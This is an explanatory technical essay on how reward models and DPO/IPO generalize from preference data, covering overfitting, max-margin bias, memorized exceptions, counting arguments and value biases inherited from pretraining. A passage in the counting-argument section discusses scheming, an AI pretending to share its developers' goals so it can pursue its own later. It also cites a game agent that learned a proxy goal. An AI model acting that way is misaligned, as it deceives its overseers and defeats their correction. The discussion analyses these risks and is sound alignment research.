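Reward models are still usually trained for a single pass over the data. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trains a 72-billion-parameter reward model for one pass over 82,000 preference pairs, because longer training gave worse results. *RLBFF* (2025) stops after one pass for models that output a score, to avoid overfitting, but uses three passes for reward models that write out their judgments. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also uses a single pass when training all of a model's weights.

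Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes over the data. The training loss dropped sharply after each pass, as the training pairs began to repeat. Validation loss and accuracy were best after the first pass, when accuracy was 65 percent on PRISM and 72 percent on a second dataset. Accuracy was slightly lower by the end of training.

Extra passes over the training data don't hurt in every study. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) found that reward models trained with low-rank adapters reached their best validation loss after two passes, though it used one pass when training all the weights. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports no significant fall in accuracy after five passes. *RewardBench 2* (2025) selected the best model for each of 18 combinations of base model and training data, and eight of those models had trained for two passes.

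Some of this disagreement probably comes from measuring different things. The five-pass result and the *RewardBench 2* scores are accuracies, which inflated margins need not affect. But *RewardBench 2* also trained policies against 17 reward models and found that several of those trained for more than one epoch did well. This is better evidence that a second pass can be harmless, though it is not conclusive, because the paper reports the best checkpoint from each policy's training, which would not show a later decline.

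Apart from limiting the number of passes, developers have no agreed way to regularize reward models. Lambert's textbook notes that many well-known projects modified the Bradley-Terry loss without arriving at a best practice. Some of these modifications don't limit the margin. Verhoeven and colleagues used a centering penalty, introduced by Eisenstein and colleagues, which keeps the average of the two scores in a pair close to zero, so scores of 50 and −50 incur no penalty. Meta's Llama 2 used a loss that subtracts an extra amount from Δ when labelers expressed a strong preference, which pushes the margin higher. Meta dropped this for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk with scale.

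A penalty on the scores themselves does limit how large they get. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses one to rank AI agents' attempts at software tasks. For a group of eight attempts, the method compares 20 of the 28 possible pairs, then fits a separate Bradley-Terry score to each attempt while penalizing the squares of the scores. This is close to the setting of Zhu and colleagues, because each attempt has its own score and few comparisons. Without the penalty, an attempt that won all its comparisons would have an infinite score.

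### The same problem in DPO, and the finite target of IPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but it treats the policy's probabilities as rewards and so inherits the problem. For one preference pair, the margin in its loss is β × h, where

h = log [π(preferred) / π_start(preferred)] − log [π(rejected) / π_start(rejected)]

The quantity h measures how far training has shifted the odds between the two answers. The loss keeps falling as the margin β × h grows, so h can increase without limit, and the rejected answer's probability shrinks towards zero relative to the preferred one's. β was meant to keep the policy near the starting model, but here it only sets how much h must change to produce a given margin.

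*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) showed that when one answer always beats another, the optimal DPO policy never gives the losing answer, whatever the value of β. A small sample can easily make an answer look like it always wins when it doesn't. If people prefer an answer 80 percent of the time, it has a 51 percent chance of winning all three of three comparisons.

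In theory, RLHF has the same optimal policy as DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is safer in practice because its reward models are underfitted. Regularization keeps their scores finite, so a penalty can restrain the policy. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this protection, though developers can still stop its training early.

Their alternative is identity preference optimization (IPO). In RLHF and DPO the quantity to maximize is the log-odds that people will prefer an answer, which has no upper limit. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.99 adds 4.6 to the log-odds, and raising it from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds another 4.6. IPO maximizes the probability itself, so the second improvement is worth only 0.0099 and can't outweigh the penalty for leaving the starting model. The resulting loss for a preference pair is, up to a constant factor:

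loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

This sets a finite target for h. Training increases h when it is below the target and decreases it when it is above. With β = 0.1 the target is 5, which shifts the odds between the two answers by a factor of 148. With β = 1 the target is 0.5, which shifts them by a factor of 1.6. The penalty strength therefore limits this shift again, as intended, even when every label looks certain.

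Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues checked this with three possible answers, a, b and c, and one comparison of each pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. DPO ended with a policy that always produced answer a, at every β they tried. IPO stayed close to the starting policy when β was large. They also warn that if an answer never wins a comparison, DPO drives its probability to zero. This would affect many answers in real data, because most appear in too few comparisons to have had much chance of winning.

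These tests involved no language models, but developers have since used IPO to train them. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) bases one version of its safety training on IPO, on the grounds that DPO's implied reward is unbounded and can overwhelm the penalty.

A finite target has its own problems. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the target is relative to the starting model. Suppose that model makes the rejected answer e^8 times as likely as the preferred one. Meeting a target of 5 exactly still leaves the rejected answer e^3, or about 20, times as likely, so the policy ranks the pair wrongly with zero loss. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO controls the ratio between two answers but not the probability of either. The pair would still meet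 the target if the preferred answer became 10 times less likely and the rejected one 1,480 times less likely, with the lost probability going to answers that no labeler had compared.

### Early stopping, score penalties and soft labels compared

The table compares the remedies for reward models on the three-option example. It shows the fitted scores relative to option 1 when the only comparison comes out wrong. The text below gives the settings for rows that require a choice.

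| Training | Option 2 minus option 1 | Option 3 minus option 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | −1 | −1 |
| Bradley-Terry loss, run to the end | −1 | +∞ |
| Early stopping after one step | −1 | −0.5 |
| Penalty on squared scores | −0.99 | −0.22 |
| Soft labels, stopped in time | about −1 | about −0.5 |
| Soft labels, run to the end | 0 | 0 |

For early stopping, the calculation uses a result from Zhu and colleagues, who proved that if all scores start equal, one step of gradient descent makes each option's score proportional to its wins minus its losses. Wins minus losses come to 461 for option 1, −462 for option 2 and 1 for option 3, and the table assumes a step size that makes the first difference correct. A single lucky win can't put an option on top. Early stopping adds no computation and needs no change to the loss, but it also ends training before the model fully learns well-supported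 preferences. The scores depend on how often labelers compared an option as well as on how good it is. For example, an option that won 30 of its 50 comparisons gets 10, while one that won all five gets 5.

The score penalty in the table is 1.5 times the sum of the squared scores. It hardly affects the difference that rests on a thousand comparisons, but it keeps the one that rests on a single comparison small. If the multiplier were below 0.75, option 3 would still rank first. The penalty also doesn't help distinguish strong evidence from weak when every pair occurs only once. If a network fitted each pair separately, this penalty would hold every margin at about 0.29, equivalent to a 57 percent preference. A preference shared by 99 percent of people would then get the same margin as one shared by 55 percent.

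Soft labels preserve well-supported reward differences and discount those that rest on few comparisons, but training must still stop in time. Zhu and colleagues proved that all rewards become equal if their algorithm runs to convergence. They also devised a version that weights each pair by the model's confidence. In theory it keeps the rewards from becoming equal, but in preliminary experiments it overfitted and performed worse.

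Soft labels can also erase correct evidence, including when developers use them to counter wrong labels. In 300 pairs in the company's data, the shorter answer is the more honest one. Suppose the reward model learns the length shortcut during its first pass and gives the honest answer in one of these pairs a probability of 0.1. With b = 0.7, the new label is 0.37, which favors the longer, less honest answer. Early stopping and score penalties don't change the labels, but they also limit how much the model can learn from a rare comparison, whether or not the labeler was right.

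## Which of the fitting reward functions gradient descent selects

Gradient descent ends up at a particular reward function among those that rank every training pair correctly. The Bradley-Terry loss alone doesn't determine which one, because scaling up the scores of any of them lowers the loss further. When the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, a theorem identifies the one gradient descent selects, and a small example shows how a model can memorize an exception and keep the shortcut that the exception contradicts.

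### The maximum-margin theorem

Suppose a reward model describes each response by a list of numbers, its features, and multiplies each feature by a weight to get the score. The reward margin of a pair is then

Δ = w · d, where d = features of the preferred response − features of the rejected response

Each preference pair becomes a list of numbers d, and fitting the pair means making w · d positive. This is logistic regression, a standard method for sorting examples into two classes, with every example in the positive class.

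Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where gradient descent leads in this setting. They assume that the data is separable, meaning that some choice of weights gives every pair a positive margin. With small enough steps, the weights then grow without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. Their direction, which is all that matters for ranking, converges from any starting point to the solution of this problem:

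minimize ‖w‖² subject to w · d ≥ 1 for every pair

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Among all weight vectors of a given length, the one in this direction makes the smallest margin in the dataset as large as possible, so it is known as the maximum-margin solution. The loss does not explicitly require this direction, so gradient descent's tendency to find it is called an implicit bias.

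The bias comes from the exponential tail of the loss. Once margins are large, a pair with margin Δ contributes its feature difference to the gradient with a weight of about e^(−Δ). A pair with a margin of 10 therefore gets about 22,000 times the weight of a pair with a margin of 20. The pairs with the smallest margins account for nearly all further movement, so the weights gradually become a combination of those pairs' feature differences. If such a combination gives all of those pairs the same margin, it solves the minimization problem.

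Gradient descent converges very slowly to the maximum-margin direction. The distance to it typically shrinks as 1/log(t) after t steps, so halving the distance requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The loss falls much faster, as 1/t, so rankings can keep changing long after the loss is close to zero. Soudry and colleagues saw something similar in an image network trained on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, but the validation error rate fell from 12.4 to 8.9 percent. They recommend using the error rate, not the loss, to decide when to stop training.

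That advice suits clean labels better than preference data. If a model can separate all the pairs, the maximum-margin solution ranks every mislabeled pair in the wrong order, and the hardest pairs influence it most. The reward models that Verhoeven and colleagues trained became slightly less accurate after their first pass through the training data.

The theorem applies exactly to a reward model only if training changes just the final scoring layer and leaves the features fixed. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys extensions of it. One covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. Once the loss of such a network is low enough, its weights converge in direction to a stationary point of the same problem, with the network's output in place of w · d. A stationary point meets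 the first-order conditions for an optimum but may not be even a local optimum. Transformers have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer. Networks with skip connections are generally not homogeneous, and Vardi describes their implicit bias as not well understood.

The result also depends on the optimizer. Soudry and colleagues found that in a small test problem, Adam, an adaptive version of gradient descent common in language-model training, settled on a different direction than plain gradient descent. For real reward models, the theorem therefore explains how training can select one fitting function over others, but it doesn't predict which one.

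### A shortcut that survives its exception

Suppose d has three entries: the difference in honesty (the intended value), the difference in length, and a private mark, such as an odd phrase that occurs in only one pair. In most pairs d = (1, 3, 0), so the preferred response is more honest and much longer. In one exception d = (1, −3, m), so the preferred response is more honest but much shorter, and it has a private mark of size m.

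With m = 0, the weights must satisfy w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1. Adding the two conditions gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the smallest solution is (1, 0, 0). The model has learned the value and ignores length. A single exception is enough to produce this solution, however many ordinary pairs there are, because identical pairs impose the same condition.

With m = 4, the second condition becomes w₁ − 3w₂ + 4w₃ ≥ 1. The weights (1, 0, 0) still fit every pair, but they are no longer the smallest that do. The solution is a combination of the two kinds of pair, a(1, 3, 0) + b(1, −3, 4), and giving both a margin of 1 means that

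10a − 8b = 1

−8a + 26b = 1

This gives a = 17/98 and b = 9/98, so w = (13/49, 12/49, 18/49). The squared weights add up to 13/49, about a quarter of the total for (1, 0, 0), which gives the same margins. A new pair (1, −3, 0) resembles the exception but lacks its mark. Its margin is 13/49 − 36/49 = −23/49, so the model scores the longer, less honest response higher. The model ranks the original exception correctly only because the private mark adds 72/49 to the margin. Without that exception in the training data, the solution would have been (0.1, 0.3, 0), which ranks it wrongly. The model has therefore memorized the exception in the sense Feldman defined.

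The result depends on how large the private mark is, how many exceptions there are, and how much length varies. In the table, each exception has its own mark, and the last column gives the margin for a new exception that has no mark.

| Training data besides ordinary pairs | Value weight | Length weight | Weight on each mark | New exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exception, no mark | 1 | 0 | none | 1 |
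| One exception, mark of 2 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| One exception, mark of 4 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.37 | −0.47 |
| Four exceptions, marks of 4 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| One exception, mark of 4, length differences of 1 instead of 3 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

Four exceptions are enough to correct the shortcut, though one is not, because the model needs a separate weight to memorize each exception but can learn the value once for all of them. In general, k exceptions with marks of size m give the right ranking if k is greater than 2m²/9. The company in the opening example has 300 exceptions, so with marks of size 4 its model would learn honesty almost perfectly. The model would learn the shortcut instead only if the marks were larger than about 37. A dataset can therefore have enough exceptions to teach the value to a model that has difficulty telling them apart, but too few for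 a model that can easily identify each one.

### How memorizing exceptions ends learning

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, studied the same competition between a value, a shortcut and private details. Their example is a classifier that must tell cows from camels when most of the cows in its training pictures stand on grass and most of the camels stand on sand. In their simulation, the background matched the animal in 90 percent of the training examples and was five times as strong a signal as the animal itself. In the test data, the background was unrelated to the animal.

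They trained a model with and without private features, which are unique to each example. Both times, the model first relied on the background, which soon gave the right answer for nearly all the majority examples. The remaining loss came from the exceptions. Without private features, the model could reduce this loss only by putting more weight on the animal, and it generalized well after doing so. With private features, it used them to fit the exceptions, and its loss fell to zero while it still relied on the background, so there was no error left for training to reduce by increasing the weight on the animal.

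Bayat and colleagues also proved a version of this for linear models, assuming that the private features of different examples are nearly unrelated and that the background is the fastest feature to learn. In the limit, the model classifies every new example by its background. They compare this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which kept the Earth at the center and added orbits within orbits to explain the planets' backward motions.

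The proposed remedy, memorization-aware training, uses predictions from auxiliary networks that have not trained on the example in question. The main training gives more weight to examples these networks get wrong and less to those they get right. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, ordinary training reached 95.6 percent accuracy on average but only 47.2 percent on the group of pictures with the lowest accuracy. Memorization-aware training reached 92.4 percent on average and 90.5 percent on the worst group. The gain was smaller on MultiNLI, a language task, where accuracy on the worst group rose from 67.9 to 74.6 percent. With preference data, the auxiliary networks would also disagree with wrong labels, so the method would give those labels more weight.

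Preventing memorization doesn't by itself remove the shortcut. If the weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent moves them in proportion to the average of d. With 9,700 ordinary pairs and 300 exceptions, that average is 1 for honesty and 2.82 for length, so the length weight initially grows nearly three times as fast. If training stops at that point, the model ranks new exceptions by length, even if the training pairs have no private marks. Most developers train for a single pass, which limits memorization but may also end before the exceptions have corrected the shortcut.

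### Simple patterns come first

In Bayat and colleagues' simulation, the widespread pattern came first and the exceptions later, which fits an older finding about image networks. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) followed up Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiments by testing whether networks treat real data the same way as noise. They trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points. With real data, the networks got some pictures right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, which suggests that the easy ones followed patterns shared with many other pictures. With random inputs, every example was about equally hard.

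They then replaced between 20 and 80 percent of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on validation pictures peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, then fell as they fitted the noise. The researchers measured complexity by counting the pictures so close to a decision boundary that a tiny change would alter the network's answer. That number rose sharply as the networks fitted the noise. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, slowed the memorization of random labels with little effect on what the network learned from real ones.

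Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, explain this order by the way gradient descent averages the changes that would improve the fit to each example. When the same change helps many examples, their contributions add up, while a change that helps only one example is divided by the size of the dataset. They illustrate this with four training examples that each have one private feature and one feature shared by all four. The average gradient is four times as strong on the shared feature as on any private one. After training, the shared feature has a weight of 0.8 and each private feature 0.2, so a new example with the shared feature and an unfamiliar private feature gets 80 percent of the correct output. Without the shared feature, the model fits the four training examples using only their private features, and its output for the new example is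 zero.

For preference data, this suggests that the network mostly learns patterns shared by many pairs early in training and fits random labeling errors later. But it also fits correct exceptions to a shortcut late. Until it has learned the feature that explains them, they contradict the common pattern just as wrong labels do.

A pattern can also be simple without being the intended one. Length is easy to compute from a response, whereas judging honesty takes knowledge of the subject. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an overview of this research, cautions that simpler functions do not always generalize better, and that what counts as simple depends on the architecture and the training objective. In the worked example, simplicity depends on how much each feature varies. Honesty explains every pair and length explains only most of them, but length differences are three times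 as large, so a small weight on length has a large effect. When length differences shrink to 1, as in the last row of the table, the model ranks new exceptions correctly. In a real reward model, the pretrained network largely determines how much each feature varies.

### The same data with a different readout

Small design choices can change what a model learns from the same pairs. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of getting a reward from a language model. An explicit reward model applies a scoring layer to the network's internal representation of the whole response, as InstructGPT's did. An implicit reward model uses DPO's reward formula, which depends on how much more probable the response has become since training began. Both were trained from the same language model, on the same pairs, with the Bradley-Terry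 loss.

In a controlled test, researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models from four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Four preferred responses expressed agreement, and four rejected ones expressed disagreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly, even for new prompts. When the researchers reworded the responses without changing their meaning, the explicit models still ranked them all correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2 percent correctly, far worse than guessing.

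The cause lies in how one training step affects other responses. Write h for the internal representation of a response, and assume that training changes only the last layer. For an explicit model, a step on one pair changes the score of a new response in proportion to

h(new) · [h(preferred) − h(rejected)]

If an explicit reward model represents "I agree" and "That's my view too" similarly, raising the score of one raises the score of the other. An implicit model keeps separate output weights for every token. Suppose each response is a single token and a labeler prefers "Yes" to "No". A gradient step on this pair raises the output weights for "Yes", lowers those for "No" and leaves all others alone, so the difference in reward between "Sure" and "Nope" never changes. Razin and colleagues proved that in this setting an implicit model stays at 50 percent accuracy on unseen tokens however long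 it trains. For the explicit model, they used a theorem by Soudry and colleagues to show that the scoring layer converges to the maximum-margin solution over the representation differences, so the model eventually ranks correctly every new pair that this solution does.

In longer responses, training that raises the reward of a preferred response can even lower the reward of its paraphrase, because when two different tokens are both likely in the same place, raising the probability of one tends to lower that of the other. This effect would explain the 2 percent.

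The researchers also trained both kinds on ordinary preference data, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy in percent. UltraFeedback is a dataset of general chat, and RewardMATH contains solutions to math problems.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
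| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another source | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The most striking result is in the fifth row. Explicit and implicit models trained on RewardMATH were equally accurate on new pairs from the same source, but on mathematics from another source the explicit models were nearly perfect and the implicit ones were close to chance. A developer with only the first test set would have had no reason to prefer either kind.

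However, implicit reward models trained on chat did ten points better than explicit ones on mathematics and code. Reliance on particular tokens doesn't explain this result, and Razin and colleagues leave it open. Their proofs assume fixed representations, though they trained the whole network in their experiments.

An earlier paper, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024), found smaller differences in the same direction. Explicit and implicit reward models were about equally accurate on new pairs from the training source, with the explicit model ahead in 52 percent of experiments. On data from other sources, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90 percent of experiments, by 3 points on average and 7 at most. The comparison was less tightly controlled, since the researchers trained the implicit models for two epochs and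 the explicit ones for one.

Some researchers had suspected a different cause. An implicit reward model is also a language model that writes responses, and writing a good response may be harder than recognizing one. Razin and colleagues tested this on a task where the difference in difficulty is especially large, finding a route through a network of points that visits each exactly once and returns to the start. The implicit models distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than the explicit models, but produced no correct routes. Evidently they could learn to judge routes without learning to generate them.

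DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy in theory, but these experiments show that training on finite data with gradient descent can make them rate new responses differently.

### Optimizer, architecture and volume

Researchers disagree about how much of the bias towards simple functions comes from gradient descent rather than from the network's architecture. Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, and if simple functions occupy a much larger volume of parameter space than complex ones, almost any search that ends in a good fit will tend to find a simple one. The overview *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* cites work by Valle-Pérez and collaborators, who showed in theory and in experiments that randomly chosen weights are exponentially more likely to produce a simple function than a complex one.

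The overview also describes evidence that the optimizer's path affects which solution a network learns. Several studies found that networks learn linear patterns in data before nonlinear ones. Saxe and Sodhani describe learning as a race between possible solutions, in which the one the network learns fastest tends to dominate, and solutions that work for many examples get larger and more consistent updates.

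The two explanations make different predictions for the worked example. If one drew weight vectors in random directions and kept those that fit both kinds of training pair when m = 4, about 38 percent of them would rank the new exception correctly. Gradient descent, run for long enough, never ranks it correctly because it favors the shortcut. The outcome in this example therefore depends on the optimizer and can't be predicted from volume alone.

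Architecture can change the outcome even if the optimizer stays the same. Vardi describes diagonal networks, which pass each feature through its own chain of weights and, like the model in the example, compute a weighted sum. With two layers, gradient descent favors solutions with a small sum of absolute weights rather than a small sum of squared weights. In the worked example, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights is (0, 1/3, 1/2), which puts no weight on honesty. It combines the length shortcut with a memorized exception, and it is simpler than the earlier solution in that it uses two features instead of three. However, if the initial weights are large and training stops at a fixed loss, the same kind of network behaves as if it were minimizing the sum of squares.

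Neither explanation is sufficient alone. The difference between Adam and ordinary gradient descent can't come from volume, because the set of possible functions is the same for both. Razin and colleagues changed only how they computed the reward. The distinction affects which remedies could work for a developer. If volume mattered most, changing the optimizer would do little, and a better reward model would need different data or a different architecture.

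### The counting argument

One argument holds that training will probably produce a function that doesn't judge new cases by the intended values, because only a few of the functions that fit the feedback do. The argument is best known from the debate about scheming, in which an AI system might pretend to share its developers' goals in order to pursue its own later. The researcher Joe Carlsmith observed that many different goals could lead a schemer to score well in training, whereas a non-scheming model needs fairly specific goals to do so. He argued that, other things being equal, one should therefore expect training to select a schemer.

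Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalize at all. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that fit the training set has more than 430 million digits. The share of these functions that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute. Yet networks trained on the task do generalize, and wider networks, which can represent more functions, usually generalize better.

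The argument fails in the same way for preferences. There are 2^10,000 ways to rank 10,000 new pairs, and fewer than one in 10^86 of them agree with people on at least 60 percent of the pairs. Yet reward models routinely exceed 60 percent on new pairs.

Bad solutions exist, so a lack of them does not explain the failure. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit the training set but do badly on new data. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on the test data, and they often lay close to the good solution that ordinary training found. Belrose and Pope say the error is to give every fitting function the same probability when training does not sample them uniformly.

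*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) adds that "uniformly" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses a space to sample from. It illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which three reasonable ways of drawing a random chord in a circle give probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4 that the chord is longer than the side of an inscribed triangle. The worked example has the same problem. Measuring length in units three times as large leaves the reward functions and the data unchanged, but raises the share of random weight vectors that rank the new exception correctly from 38 to 61 percent.

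Defenders of the counting argument, including the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, answer that one should count settings of the weights, not functions. Simple functions then get more of the total because more settings produce them, and the count no longer predicts that networks fail to generalize. This answers the objection about addition, but the argument now depends mostly on the claim about which functions are simple. To conclude that training will miss the intended values, one has to show that unintended values are simpler or easier to learn, and the number of alternatives doesn't establish that. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes a middle position in its author's comments, which say that counting gives some evidence, but less the further the chosen space is from how training works.

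Belrose and Pope go too far in the other direction when they say that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalize the way humans want. Most of their evidence concerns accuracy on new examples of the same task, where a reward model that scores by length can also do well. The implicit reward models that ranked only 2 percent of paraphrases correctly had generalized perfectly to new prompts. The success of deep learning shows that gradient descent avoids the vast majority of fitting functions, which behave arbitrarily on new data, but it is much weaker evidence that gradient descent avoids the few that follow a widespread, easily learned shortcut.

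Which of those few gradient descent selects depends on the data, and sometimes a small change in the data is enough to change the result. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points to the video-game agent that learned to run to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin. When its developers moved the coin to a random position in just a couple of percent of training episodes, the agent learned to go for the coin. It could have memorized those episodes and kept running to the end in all the others, but going for the coin was apparently easier to learn.

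## What the pretrained model contributes, and how much feedback changes it

The pattern a network learns most easily depends on what it already represents. Reward models start as pretrained language models. A language model predicts text better if it can tell a polite writer from a rude one, or a frank answer from an evasive one, so it probably represents something like politeness and honesty before it sees any preference pairs. Feedback then only has to select a concept the model already has, which takes far fewer labels than teaching a new one.

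### Pretraining as a prior

Choosing one rule out of 1,000 candidates takes 10 bits of information, and choosing one out of a million takes 20. Agreement between labelers suggests that each label carries 0.36 bits of signal. At that rate, 28 labels could be enough to choose among 1,000 candidates, and 56 among a million, if the candidates disagree about the labeled pairs. The Occam bound is likewise strong when fine-tuning changes a pretrained model only slightly, because a small change takes few bits to specify.

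An experiment by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, suggests that feedback does work this way. They trained reward models on users' votes for answers on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. A model trained only on votes from the mathematics forum did about as well on general tests as one trained on votes from all the forums. It agreed with people's choices between chatbot answers 62.9 percent of the time, compared with 62.8 percent for the other model, and scored 83.3 percent on RewardBench, a widely used collection of test pairs, where the other scored 84.4 percent. Votes about mathematics could hardly teach an untrained model what makes a good answer on other subjects, so they probably strengthened a general notion of a good answer that the pretrained model already had. The result doesn't show how much of that notion concerns content rather than style.

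In Bayesian terms, the pretrained network supplies a prior: the odds of different rules before any feedback arrives. Suppose a learner is deciding whether honesty or length is the rule behind the company's 10,000 labels, and allows for 16 percent of labels being wrong. Bayes' rule gives

odds of honesty after the data = odds before × (0.84 / 0.16)^k

Here k is the number of exceptions in which labelers chose the more honest answer, minus the number in which they chose the longer one. The 9,700 ordinary pairs don't change the odds, because both rules predict their labels equally well. Nine exceptions would overcome a prior of a million to one in favor of length, and the company has 300. Without exceptions, the odds would stay at their starting value even after ten million labels. Gradient descent doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, and a large network can memorize the exceptions and keep the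 length rule. But if the data contains no exceptions, no training method can use the labels to distinguish the two rules.

Under gradient descent, the prior depends partly on how strongly the pretrained network represents each feature. In the worked example with one exception and a mark of 4, the model ranked new exceptions by length. If the network had represented honesty as strongly as length, with a difference of 3 instead of 1, the margin for a new exception would have been 0.53 instead of −0.47. A good starting model can therefore make up for scarce exceptions, and a poor one can make the shortcut harder to remove.

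### Values in ten open reward models

A prior can also favor some values over others when people's feedback provides little evidence for choosing between them. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward models inherit value biases from pretraining*, looked for such biases in ten leading open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Six started from Meta's Llama models and four from Google's Gemma models.

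Their method, exhaustive token search, has a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This finds the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers with certainty, without sampling responses. An earlier search compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

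Christian and colleagues measured the difference using a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. A full search takes a separate computation for every token, so for the main comparison they scored only nouns from the dictionary. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

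Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as answers to the "best" questions than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the "worst" questions, which makes it unlikely that the models score some words higher whatever the question. The effect was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). But Llama-based models preferred agency only relative to Gemma-based models. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Llama-based models had on average 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

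A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. On the "best" questions, Llama-based models favored words about authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models favored words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the difference for care reversed on the "worst" questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same models ranked the words higher on both kinds of question, so those differences may reflect familiarity with the words more than values.

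If the reward models inherited these preferences, the language models they started from should have them too. Christian and colleagues measured the probabilities that small Llama and Gemma models assigned to the agency and communion words as answers. They found the same split in both the versions trained to follow instructions and those trained only to predict text.

They also used a version of DPO's reward formula to work out what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. The raw ratio of the two models' probabilities can be huge for junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so the researchers weighted it by the token's average probability:

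score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. Of about 85,500 tokens, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

### How much preference data closes the gap

The ten reward models differed in more than their starting points, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same data, settings and Bradley-Terry loss for both, with two passes over the data. They trained one model from each on 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, and the others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

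In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 training steps, and never closed. Both models had moved towards each other. The Gemma-based one raised its score for "choice" and lowered it for "neighbors", while the Llama-based one raised its score for "families" and lowered it for "decision". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training. By then the models had seen roughly 50,000 pairs and were still on their first pass through the data, so a lack of new pairs can't explain why the rankings stopped changing.

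The researchers compared the finished models and found that the amount of data made a difference but its source made little. Narrowing the gap took about 100,000 pairs or more. This threshold is rough because it comes from a handful of training runs. It is also high for such a simple question, since one bit is enough to say which of two words is better. Presumably very few of the 100,000 labels were relevant to that question.

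In an exploratory test, a reward model that started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B preferred communion words even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the other models did not close after training on 106,000 pairs, and in the Skywork run it seemed to widen. Christian and colleagues also found a striking gap between the Llama- and Gemma-based reward models from *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, which had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. However, those models keep the original language model's output layer, and an extra term in their loss preserves its ability to write text. This may also preserve the original model's preferences, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training on 630,000 pairs would leave the gap open.

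Christian and colleagues list other limits. Their models were small, and they tracked only two dimensions of value during training; correcting many at once may take more data. One-word answers also restrict the questions one can ask, although earlier searches for longer answers found similar patterns. Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer. The experiments show that the choice between them still depended partly on the starting model after feedback, not that either model had departed from what its labelers wanted.

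### The same pattern in trained policies

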